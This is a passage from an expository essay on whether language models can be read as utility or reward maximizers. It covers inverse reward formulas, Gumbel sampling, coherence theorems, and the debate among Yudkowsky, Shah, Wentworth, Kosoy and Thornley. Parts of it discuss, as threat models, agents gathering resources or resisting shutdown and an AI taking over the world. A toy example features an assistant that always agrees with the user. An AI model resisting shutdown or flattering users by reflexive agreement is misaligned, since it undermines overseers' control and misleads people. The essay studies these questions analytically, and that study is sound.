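Over a whole reply, each added number cancels against the next subtraction, and only $-\Phi$ of the prompt remains. This shifts the utility of every reply to the prompt by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. This operation is called potential-based shaping. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) connects it to the fact that adding a constant to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we add 5 to both logits after "tea", the inverse formula subtracts 5 from the reward for "tea" and adds 5 to the reward for whichever token follows.

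After prompt A, the toy model has eight token rewards: two for the first token, two after "tea", two after "coffee", and one for each end token that follows "please". Its policy constrains these rewards through only three probabilities, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, so five rewards remain free, one for each position where the model writes a token. Cao and colleagues make the same count for decision problems in general and prove that, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, each choice of values $V$ corresponds to exactly one reward function. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the compatible reward functions, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to tasks of fixed length with very general sets of states and actions.

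This freedom bears on whether a model plans ahead. The plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* for the 2026 ICML conference concludes that a chatbot that has learned to predict perfectly acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance." The toy model fits that description when all the reward is on the end token, because it writes "tea" only for the sake of what can follow. But if the rewards are the log-probabilities, every future value is zero, so only the immediate reward counts and the same model is completely shortsighted. Both descriptions give identical probabilities, so we can't use the probabilities to determine which is right. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards implicitly assume the shortsighted version.

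### Measuring against a reference model

When developers train a chat model on human feedback, they commonly maximize a reward while penalizing the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference model's distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$. Since that divergence contains the entropy of $p$, the objective

$$\sum_y p(y)\,R(y) - \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

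is the entropy-regularized objective again, with utility $R(y) + \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The unique optimum is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')}}.$$

A reward of zero for every reply leaves the reference model unchanged, and a reward of ln 2 for one reply doubles its odds against a reply with zero reward. $R/\beta$ replaces $R$ if the penalty has weight $\beta$.

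We can again run this backward. For any model and any reference model that both give every reply a positive probability, the reward $R(y) = \ln\big(p(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ makes the model optimal. But the ranking of replies now depends on the reference. Here is the toy model after prompt A beside an invented reference model:

| Reply | Toy model | Reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
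| tea please | 0.48 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| tea | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| coffee please | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The model's most frequent reply has the lowest reward. Without the reference model, "tea please" had the highest utility of the four replies. The right reference depends on how developers trained the model, and we can't identify it from the model's present behavior.

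### Making the random seed part of the history

Another fix keeps plain utility maximization but changes the histories. A computer samples by drawing random numbers and converting them into a token. If the history includes those numbers, the next token is no longer random.

The Gumbel-max trick makes this explicit. For each token, the computer draws an independent number from the standard Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. It adds this noise to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. To find how often token $v$ wins, we add up, over all possible totals $x$, the chance that $v$ gets $x$ and every other token gets less. With $S = \sum_u e^{z_u}$, this is

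$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_v - x}\exp\!\left(-S e^{-x}\right)dx = \frac{e^{z_v}}{S},$$

which is the softmax probability. In the toy model after prompt A, the logit of "tea" exceeds that of "coffee" by ln 4, or about 1.39. "Coffee" wins when its noise is larger by more than that, which happens 20 percent of the time.

Researchers use this method in practice. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the noise values as the sampler's random state and holds them fixed to find out what a model would have written after a different input. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It records the noise behind an essay, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to produce a version for the new score. If we replay noise on the toy model and switch from prompt A to prompt B, the drink changes from tea to coffee in 50 percent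 of draws and never from coffee to tea. It stays tea in 30 percent of draws and coffee in 20 percent.

When the history includes the sampling noise, each position again has a single correct token, so the deviation count works exactly as it does for a greedy model. The proof doesn't require the history to consist only of text.

However, the function's ranking now depends on differences that no user could see. "Tea please" ranks above "coffee please" with one set of noise values and below it with another, even though the two conversations read the same. The ranking also depends on the sampling software. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that there are several ways to sample from the same softmax probabilities. For example, one program could draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "tea" if it is below 0.8, while another writes "tea" if it is 0.2 or more.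 Both write "tea" 80 percent of the time, but if the number is 0.1, the first writes "tea" and the second writes "coffee". The two programs therefore need different utility functions, even with the same network at the same temperature.

### Random-utility models

Economists and psychologists who study human choice have long faced a similar problem, because people often choose differently when they get the same options twice. In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed average utility, and on every occasion the chooser adds fresh noise to each one and picks the option with the highest total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the softmax of the fixed utilities. The Gumbel-max trick uses the same arithmetic, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* traces its origins to work by Luce in 1959 and Yellott in 1977. A random-utility model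 treats the noise as part of the chooser's momentary valuation, whereas the seed repair makes it part of the history being ranked.

For a single set of options, this model fits any probabilities above zero. We set each option's fixed utility to the logarithm of its probability, so the toy model's four replies again get ln 0.48, ln 0.32, ln 0.18 and ln 0.02.

The construction restricts the choice probabilities only when the same utilities have to cover several sets of options. If a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, the odds are four to one in each case. Under the Gumbel version with fixed utilities, these odds multiply, so the model must pick A over C with odds of sixteen to one, or 94 percent of the time. A rate of only 60 percent would contradict that version. Researchers who fit random-utility models to chat models' survey answers therefore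 depend on the assumption that utilities stay the same from question to question. If utilities may vary with the prompt, any three percentages will fit.

### Reading a reward model out of any language model

More than a year before Blondel and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues concluded that a language model's logits are always the optimal scores for some reward, though they added that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved." They were studying direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without first building a separate reward model. Their conclusion followed from their proof of a one-to-one relation between token rewards and optimal scores.

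They also examined a trained model's token rewards. They inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job title into a summary of an online post about a job negotiation. Relative to the reference model, the trained model's token rewards singled out the erroneous words and changed little elsewhere. This finding covers one trained model on selected examples, and the algebra would have produced token rewards whether or not they tracked the errors.

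Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the inverse formula to ordinary language models in *Generalist Reward Models*. A reward model scores replies so that developers can train a chat model on the scores, and building one normally requires a large collection of human judgments. Li and colleagues instead compute an "endogenous reward" from the logits of an existing model. For a complete reply, this reward is the reply's log-probability multiplied by a temperature, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If two replies answer the same prompt, the one the model was more likely to write therefore gets the higher reward.

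They tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the better of two replies. With a general-purpose model of 7 billion parameters, the method averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the best trained reward model they tested. Its advantage came mainly from ordinary chat, where it scored 84.7 percent. It scored 53.2 percent on code and 49.4 percent on the hardest pairs, about the same as random guessing. In a second experiment, they trained a mathematics model on its own endogenous reward, and its average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

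The method's success depends on the training data and doesn't follow from the identity between policies and rewards. A network with random weights also has an endogenous reward and is exactly optimal for it, but we'd have no reason to expect that reward to be higher for better replies. Li and colleagues explain that replies that occur often in the data get high rewards, so the reward is useful where common replies also tend to be good. They warn that a model trained this way could reinforce its own biases, including factual errors that fit its learned patterns.

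Their theoretical guarantees assume that the source of the training text was optimal for some unknown true reward plus an entropy bonus. By the bijection, any source that gives every token a positive probability meets this condition, with its own log-probabilities as the reward. That reward reflects quality only if we also assume that the source's preferences were good.

The improvement in mathematics doesn't come from the entropy-regularized objective either, since the original model already maximizes that objective. Li and colleagues maximize the reward without the entropy bonus in their theory, and use a small KL weight of 0.01 in their experiment. Both choices favor replies that were already likely under the original model. Li and colleagues also show that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the improved model is already optimal for the reward read from it.

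The extracted reward also changes with the system prompt. Li and colleagues gave the same model system prompts for different fields and had it judge pairs of replies from an academic test set. The model agreed with the reference judgments 76.9 percent of the time with the academic prompt and 30.4 percent of the time with the entertainment prompt. Since the system prompt is part of the token history, a single utility function over histories is consistent with both results.

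For a prompt with $N$ possible replies, a policy has $N - 1$ independent probabilities, and a utility function with an arbitrary zero point has $N - 1$ independent differences. The logarithm pairs each set of probabilities with exactly one set of utility differences. Every policy therefore has a utility function, whether the model was trained on encyclopedias or has random weights, so learning that a model has one doesn't rule out any policy.

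## Why does a description that fits every policy tell us nothing?

A claim about how a model behaves is informative to the extent that it rules out possible behavior. Suppose we ask a greedy chat model to choose between tea and coffee, then between coffee and water, then between water and tea, each time in a new conversation. There are eight possible patterns of answers. Six fit a ranking of the drinks, and the other two go in a circle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. So the claim that the model has a strict ranking of the three drinks rules out two of the eight patterns. With ten drinks, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns, of which only 3.6 million fit a ranking. The same claim then rules out all but roughly one pattern in ten million.

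If the utility function assigns numbers to token histories instead of drinks, the three choices have no option in common, because answering "tea" to the first question produces a different history from answering "tea" to the third. We can then fit any of the eight patterns by giving utility 1 to whichever answer the model gives and 0 to the other.

The same point holds in terms of probability. Let $C$ be the claim that the model maximizes some utility function over histories, and let $B$ be any behavior we might observe. Since $C$ is true of every policy, its probability is 1 before we look at the model at all, and

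$$P(B \mid C) = P(B).$$

Someone who learns $C$ should expect exactly what they expected before, and no transcript can make $C$ more or less likely.

The claim that a model maximizes some utility function has no content if we may pick the function after seeing the policy. Suppose we instead fix the function in advance as the deviation count for a particular greedy policy $g$. Then the claim tells us a great deal, because only $g$ maximizes that function at every context.

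Shah suggests thinking of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to shorten a description. Describing someone's choices among ten outcomes pair by pair takes 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many possible choices between gambles on those outcomes, but if the person satisfies the theorem's axioms, ten numbers describe them all. When the outcomes are token histories, the deviation count doesn't shorten the description, because we need the whole policy to compute it.

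### Yudkowsky's argument

People who worry about advanced AI have used coherence to predict what very capable systems will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. His example is a traveler who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred city. Starting in San Francisco, the traveler rides to San Jose, then Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, and has spent $150 to end up in the same place. Yudkowsky states that the argument assumes the traveler also has a coherent preference for money, or for something money can buy.

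Violating the independence axiom can cost money too. In his longer essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether this person gets nothing or plays one of the first two gambles, and a switch sets which one. The switch starts on the sure million. Before the toss, that setting gives a 50 percent chance of $1 million and the other gives a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to flip the switch. If the toss then lets them play, they prefer the sure million and pay another penny to flip the switch back.

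Optimization, meaning any process that makes an agent better at something, such as training, evolution or the agent's own efforts to improve, can remove inconsistencies without aiming at coherence as such. If an agent has paid $150 for nothing, the agent or its programmers may notice and fix that particular inconsistency. Yudkowsky concludes that we shouldn't expect to be able to point to a specific blunder that a much more capable agent will make, because if a person can predict a harmful inconsistency, such an agent can easily find it too and will have removed it.

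He added many caveats. Perfect coherence takes too much computation, and even a very able reasoner might give a theorem one probability and, a moment later, give a higher probability to the theorem and a lemma that helps prove it both being true. Some designs may not be pushed toward coherence at all. An inconsistency that never harms the agent could remain, since removing it isn't worth even a little computing power. There might also be a better way of making decisions that nobody has discovered yet.

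*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concludes only that if you avoid these blunders, "we can view you as having coherence property Y." The essay's example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a budget of $100 million. A liver transplant would save one life for $1 million, and a dialysis machine would save three for $100,000. If Robert buys the transplant and turns down the machine, no single price per life is consistent with both decisions. Buying the transplant implies a price of at least $1 million, and refusing the machine implies one of no more than about $33,000. Buying the machine instead of the transplant would save two more lives and leave him with an extra $900,000. If no such swap is possible, and setting aside purchases too large for his budget, we can view him as paying a consistent price per life, though he may never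 have thought of one. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well.

The claim about Robert could easily be false, because every dollar in his budget counts the same, and so does every life. If a life saved by a transplant and a life saved by a dialysis machine were separate goods with no common measure, his two purchases would reveal no inconsistency.

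### Shah's reply

Shah criticized a longer argument that many readers had drawn from this one. According to it, capable agents will be coherent, coherent agents maximize expected utility, and agents that maximize expected utility pursue goals in the world and might gather resources or resist shutdown to reach them. He called this last kind of agent goal-directed, relying on intuition instead of defining the term. He objected that every policy maximizes the expectation of some utility function over histories, and some policies are plainly not goal-directed, so being an expected-utility maximizer can't imply being goal-directed.

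Besides the twitching robot, Shah's examples are an agent that always chooses the option labeled "A" and an agent that acts at random. He argues that even the twitching robot could be intelligent, because it could contain a model of the world that is accurate about the future and how to change it but isn't connected to the robot's motors.

A commenter suggested that the twitching robot might be dangerous, because it can't twitch if it breaks, and so would need resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat. But a robot whose motor controls are wired to a random-number generator does nothing to protect itself. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function that fits its behavior gives the highest value to breaking down on Tuesday. We write that function after seeing what the robot does, so we can't use it to predict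 that the robot will guard its power supply.

Shah later also argued that if the case for danger is sound, it should still hold in a universe where the AI can predict everything exactly. In that universe there are no gambles, so the theorem requires little more than transitivity, meaning that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It would be odd if the AI's plan to take over the world followed from that.

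The worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe has a similar problem. A utility function over histories could be "slightly wrong" because it assigns 1 instead of 0 to one history in which somebody stubs a toe. Catastrophe becomes plausible when the error concerns something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. A function that can be wrong in that way already describes an agent with large goals.

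Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from coherence theorems. The reply that training removes such odd preferences also relies on facts about how people make these systems, so it needs its own evidence.

### The traveler who likes round trips

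The taxi example shows how much depends on the preference domain. If the domain is the three cities, the traveler's choices require

$$u(\text{San Jose}) > u(\text{San Francisco}) > u(\text{Berkeley}) > u(\text{San Jose}),$$

and no numbers satisfy that. If the domain is whole trips, we need only give the round trip a higher utility than staying put, and $150 becomes the price of something the traveler likes.

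*Consistencies as meta preferences* points out that someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep traveling this loop, despite the cost. An observer who saw only the taxi receipts couldn't distinguish this person from Yudkowsky's traveler.

Yudkowsky's stated assumption about money doesn't distinguish the two travelers, because both may prefer more money to less. As with the academic and her professorship, he also needs to assume that San Francisco at the end of the loop is the same outcome as San Francisco at the beginning. Otherwise the final outcome is "San Francisco after a round trip, and $150 less", and we can't call that a loss until we know how much the traveler values round trips. So the argument that coherent agents avoid losses requires a list of which outcomes count as the same, which the coherence axioms don't provide.

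### Splitting options until nothing conflicts

Philosophers and economists discussed this problem decades before anyone applied it to AI. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines at length John Broome's example of a man named Maurice. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, though he can give a sensible reason for each.

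The usual way to restore transitivity is to split staying home into two options, because it is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when the alternative is Rome. Maurice then has a transitive ranking of four options, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

Broome saw that this rescue applies too widely. Filipović gives the example of an investor named Herb, who cares only about his returns but hates Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, hates Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. Herb seems merely confused, but if we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as separate options, his preferences are transitive. The same method works for any pattern of choices between pairs. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)$ finer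 ones of the form "A when the alternative is B", and each of them appears in exactly one pair. We can therefore give 1 to the winner of each pair and 0 to the loser, which is a small version of the all-or-nothing utility function for chat models.

Token histories make this split automatically, whereas we have to think of cowardice before we can split Maurice's options. The text before a model's answer includes the question, which normally lists the alternatives, so "tea" in reply to "Tea or coffee?" is never the same item as "tea" in reply to "Tea or water?".

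Dreier takes this splitting to its limit in *Rational preference* (1996), which claims that behavior can't reveal intransitive preferences. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. The Y she turned down and the Y she later took were available at different times and differ in other ways too, so we can count them as separate options. Dreier also thought it misleading to read decision theory as advice to maximize expected utility. A person who breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and a person who obeys them already maximizes one, so the only advice left is to obey the axioms.

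Both philosophers looked for a limit on splitting. Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would qualify, and Herb's feelings about Volkswagen presumably would not. But applying the rule requires judging which reasons are good, and Filipović shows that this quickly becomes difficult. Suppose Maurice says that if he turned down the mountains, he would only stay home and watch a documentary about them, and would feel silly. It is hard to say whether feeling silly justifies splitting the option without first deciding whether his preferences are reasonable, which we were supposed to learn from the rule.

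Dreier's remedy was to ask about comparisons that nobody could ever face. If Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, then he must also rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never choose between those two, because turning down mountaineering makes staying home cowardly, but he can imagine the comparison and report his preference. If his report doesn't fit, his preferences are intransitive after all. Filipović objects that Herb could give all the right hypothetical answers and his investment choices would still look circular. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some settings.

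The economist Amartya Sen argued more broadly, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest who takes nothing when the fruit basket holds only one apple, but takes that same apple when there is a second one beside it. Her choices violate standard consistency conditions, because adding an option she doesn't take has reversed her choice between the other two. They make sense, though, if she thinks it rude to take the last apple. We often have a fair idea of a person's objectives, values and norms, but with a chat model they are what we are trying to find out.

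### Does knowing every counterfactual help?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Shah had overstated the problem. He argued that we can learn little from a single history, but we can often find out what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, and then the appeal to preferences over histories works less well. Shah conceded that expected-utility maximization isn't vacuous when we know the counterfactual behavior, but he thought his main conclusion still held.

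For chat models the concession seems to go too far, at least if counterfactual behavior means the policy. We can run a greedy model on any text, including texts no user will ever send, and so learn as much of its policy as we want, but the deviation count fits all of it. A full set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries over them, could contradict a utility function over histories, but a policy contains only a small part of that set.

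The toy model shows how small. It has four possible replies to prompt A, which make six pairs. Under greedy decoding, its choice of first token compares "tea please" with "coffee please", since those are the replies it would go on to complete. Its choice after "tea" compares "tea please" with "tea", and its choice after "coffee", which comes up only if somebody prefills that word, compares "coffee please" with "coffee". These three comparisons link the replies in a chain:

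tea — tea please — coffee please — coffee

A circular preference requires comparisons that form a loop. In any finite tree with $N$ replies to a prompt, the model's top choices give $N-1$ comparisons, just enough to connect all the replies without a loop. The toy model's policy gives no comparison between "tea" and "coffee please". It also gives none between a reply to prompt A and a reply to prompt B, because the user chooses the prompt. The policy covers six of the 28 pairs among the model's eight histories.

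If we had the rest of the model's preferences, including those between gambles, they might well break the axioms. The model might prefer "tea" to "coffee please" despite the chain, or show the Allais pattern with replies as the prizes. So the axioms do constrain preferences over all lotteries, even lotteries over token histories. But a greedy policy doesn't determine whether the model has such preferences, or whether they would be coherent.

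Asking the model to choose between two lotteries by writing "one" or "two" does not solve the problem, because the question and the answer become part of a new history. Suppose that in three conversations the model says it prefers lottery X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. All three transcripts still have a deviation count of zero, so the model has maximized a utility function over histories. Running the lotteries for real makes no difference. If a developer tosses a coin after each answer and pastes in the prize, the same prize after a different question still belongs to a different history.

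The three answers do conflict if we assume that each one expresses a preference between the lotteries it mentions, and that lottery X is the same option in the first and third conversations. Those assumptions may be reasonable, but without them no set of answers could fail the test.

Wentworth's better examples involve assumptions of this kind. He thinks we could use coherence theorems to learn something about how the bacterium *E. coli* swims in search of food, because its energy is limited and we can say in advance what counts as waste. The prediction might be wrong, which is a sign that it has content. Shah agreed about cases like this, where the relevant resource is easy to identify, but he rejected the attempt to draw conclusions about an AI from its intelligence alone.

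### Did the original argument need goals to begin with?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, reviewed Shah's post and agreed that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behavior. She doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed it did. She read him as claiming only that if an agent has goals, coherence arguments show that expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. Kosoy thought goal-directed agents were worth studying anyway, because they are both the main source of danger from AI and the most direct way to protect against it.

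Yudkowsky's texts mostly support her. The taxi argument assumes a preference for money, and the conclusion about Robert assumes that he wants to save lives. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes agents that we can "sensibly view" as doing as well as possible at something. Shah replied that readers, including him, came away believing the stronger claim, whether or not anyone had intended it.

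The conditional claim is safer, but it can't be used to show that a capable AI will be goal-directed, because goal-directedness is its premise. Kosoy herself granted that knowing goal-directed agents maximize expected utility doesn't get us far, since the statement is vacuous without further constraints.

Coherence arguments may still help us predict how an agent with goals would change. According to AI Impacts, the threat of losing money makes an agent more coherent only if the likely loss is large enough to bother about and the agent can detect the inconsistency, can change its preferences, and sees the loss as a reason to change them. The agent might instead conclude that the loss was fine because every trade along the way was an improvement. Suppose a creature is indifferent about trading a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. If it does become more consistent, AI Impacts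 expects it to settle on about twelve blue balls for each red one, and thinks it much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue. That seems plausible, but only if the creature cared about balls from the start.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to a different step. Proponents of coherence arguments often cite theorems that supposedly show that any agent who can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley reviewed these theorems and found none with that conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links axioms about preferences to a utility function and isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show how to extract money from a bettor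 whose probabilities don't add up, which constrains the bettor's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Completeness is the weak point. Thornley describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would tip the balance. It may well not, and then the person has what he calls a preferential gap. Such a chooser might take the egg over the album one day and the album over the egg plus a dollar the next, while always preferring the egg with the dollar to the egg without. A utility function on these three options would need

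$$u(\text{album}) \ge u(\text{egg} + \$1) > u(\text{egg}) \ge u(\text{album}),$$

which is impossible.

A money pump could take a dollar from the person by offering the album for the egg, then the egg minus a dollar for the album, since neither swap goes against a preference. But nothing forces the person to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. If the person's strict preferences are transitive, and the person knows what offers are coming and can think ahead, the policy blocks every money pump that relies on gaps and never requires acting against a preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work on this person either.

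Shah disagreed with part of this. He wrote out a short theorem that an agent must avoid cycles if it names a price for every switch between possible worlds and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Shah also thought he had already made the underlying complaint, that an agent might lack the relevant preferences, in plainer terms. By the end they agreed on most of the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a real mistake.

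Thornley's objection is consistent with the vacuity argument. He describes an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer and Shah says that every agent is one, but they use different preference domains. On the domain of eggs, albums and dollars, the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility rules out some behavior, and Thornley shows that it can be false of an agent that never loses anything. On the domain of histories, even his collector counts as a maximizer, because the collector's refusal of an egg minus a dollar depends on having given up an egg earlier, and the history records that.

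## What changes when utility may depend only on how a conversation ends?

A utility function over histories can fit any policy because a history records everything that happened. Suppose instead that utility may depend only on the final outcome. Chess is close to this, since a win counts the same whichever moves led to it. The claim that an agent maximizes utility can then be false, and a short theorem identifies the agents for which it is false.

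### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, consider an agent that moves through a set of states for a fixed number of steps. At each step it sees the current state and picks an action, and the two determine the next state. The agent gets value only from the last state.

Their example is an agent that could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. If it starts in X, it ends there although it could have ended in Y, so X must be worth at least as much as Y. By the same reasoning, its staying in Y means Y must be worth at least as much as X. This holds for every pair of states, so the policy maximizes utility only if all final states are equally good, in which case every other policy does too. By contrast, an agent that heads for X from every state maximizes a utility of 1 for X and 0 for the rest.

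For the general result, we draw an arrow from final state X to final state Y if, at some point, the agent could still reach both and its policy leads to X. The policy is optimal from every starting point if and only if, for every such arrow, X is worth at least as much as Y. The theorem is that a policy is optimal only for uniform values if and only if we can get from any final state to any other by following arrows.

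One half of the proof is immediate. If arrows lead from X to Y, perhaps through other states, X is worth at least as much as Y. If arrows also lead from Y to X, the two have equal value. So if arrows lead from every final state to every other, all final states have equal value.

For the other half, suppose that following arrows from some state X doesn't lead to every other state. We assign utility 0 to X and every state reachable from it, and utility 1 to the rest. Only an arrow from a state with utility 0 to one with utility 1 could conflict with this assignment. No such arrow exists, because any state that an arrow leads to from a state with utility 0 is also reachable from X, and so has utility 0 too. The policy is therefore optimal for utilities that aren't all equal.

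Wentworth and Lorell state the condition in terms of conflicts, meaning pairs of states where the policy sometimes picks the first over the second and sometimes the reverse. A policy's choices can also form a circle without any such pair, as with the three drinks. A circle also forces the values to be equal, so the theorem holds in both directions only if circles count as conflicts. The proof in the post assumes they do.

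The argument also works if we only require the agent to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value it could reach, though two conflicting states may then differ in value by up to $\varepsilon$. It doesn't require anyone to trade with the agent or try to exploit it, so the usual objection that money pumps don't occur in real life doesn't apply.

The absence of rewards before the end is essential, because otherwise we could reward whatever the agent does at each step by enough to outweigh everything later, and every policy would be optimal again. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Suitably placed charges can produce any field, but in a region without charges only some fields are possible. Likewise, the claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out some behavior over stretches without rewards.

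The theorem doesn't show that any agent cares about final states. One commenter objected that it starts by assuming values over outcomes, while coherence theorems usually try to derive those values from preferences. Wentworth answered that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it valued something far from its current actions. That leaves open which systems make such plans.

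### The assistant that always agrees

Suppose a user opens a conversation by supporting a new tram line, opposing it, or saying they are undecided. The assistant replies once and can endorse any of the three positions, but it always endorses the user's.

An agent that keeps its current position ends up for the tram with one user when it could have ended up against it, and does the opposite with another user. If utility depends only on the final position, this behavior maximizes utility only if the agent is indifferent between the three positions.

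Most people would instead say that the assistant likes to agree. If utility depends on both the opening and final positions, we can assign 1 to the three pairs that match and 0 to the other six, and the assistant maximizes this function in every conversation. We can state this preference in a few words and use it to predict what the assistant will do on other topics. Restricting utility to final positions made the claim of coherence falsifiable, but under that restriction this preference doesn't count as a preference at all.

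But letting utility depend on pairs rules out no assistant. There are 27 possible assistants of this kind, since each of the three openings can lead to any of three endings. No pair can follow two different openings, so for any of these assistants we can assign utility 1 to the pairs it produces and 0 to the rest, and the assistant maximizes that utility. To rule some assistants out, we can let utility depend only on whether the assistant agrees with the user. In the table, "yes" means that the assistant maximizes some non-uniform utility function.

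| Assistant | Final position | Opening and final position | Agreement or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the user | no | yes | yes |
| Always ends up for the tram | yes | yes | no |
| Agrees if the user is for it, but answers "against" with "undecided" and "undecided" with "against" | no | yes | no |
| Number of the 27 assistants that fit only indifference | 6 | 0 | 18 |

The assistant that always ends up supporting the tram fails the last test because it agrees with some users and disagrees with others, although it could have agreed or disagreed with any of them. The first two assistants are each coherent on one domain but not on another, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either domain.

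Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, turn the restriction to end states into an axiom, which they call path-obliviousness. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it implies that the utility of any course of events from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$u = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

for some function $\phi$ on states. From a given start, $\phi(s)$ is the same for every option, so the ranking of end states can't vary with the start. An assistant that strictly prefers agreement breaks this axiom, because its ranking of positions changes with the user's opening. That needn't make it irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer the axiom for activities like chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, and point out that in gymnastics, figure skating and diving it matters how the athlete performs.

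### Rewards for the current state and action

The standard setup of reinforcement learning lies between utility over final states and utility over whole histories. The agent receives a Markov reward at every step, which means the reward depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent reached that state.

A Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy's choice depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do this by giving +1 for the policy's own action and −1 for any other. For a chat model that decides when to stop, this reward has the same flaw as the point system. The deviation count avoids that flaw by giving 0 for the policy's own action and −1 for any other.

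The limits appear when we want a reward that makes several chosen policies optimal and no others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are the four that always move in the same direction, and no Markov reward makes only those four optimal.

A chat example shows why. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to answer two questions in the same style, formal both times or informal both times. The state is just which question the assistant is answering. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the rewards for formal answers to the first and second question, and $i_1$ and $i_2$ the rewards for informal ones. If both consistent policies earn the maximum $M$, then

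$$f_1 + f_2 = i_1 + i_2 = M.$$

The two mixed policies earn $f_1 + i_2$ and $i_1 + f_2$, which add up to $2M$. Neither value can exceed $M$, so both equal $M$, and the assistant that switches style halfway is optimal too.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact test for policies that must be optimal in every state. The set of optimal policies must include every way of combining the actions that are acceptable in each state. So a Markov reward can't require an agent to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if all three are acceptable, so is always playing rock. For the same reason, plain expected utility can't make a sampling chat model's probabilities uniquely best.

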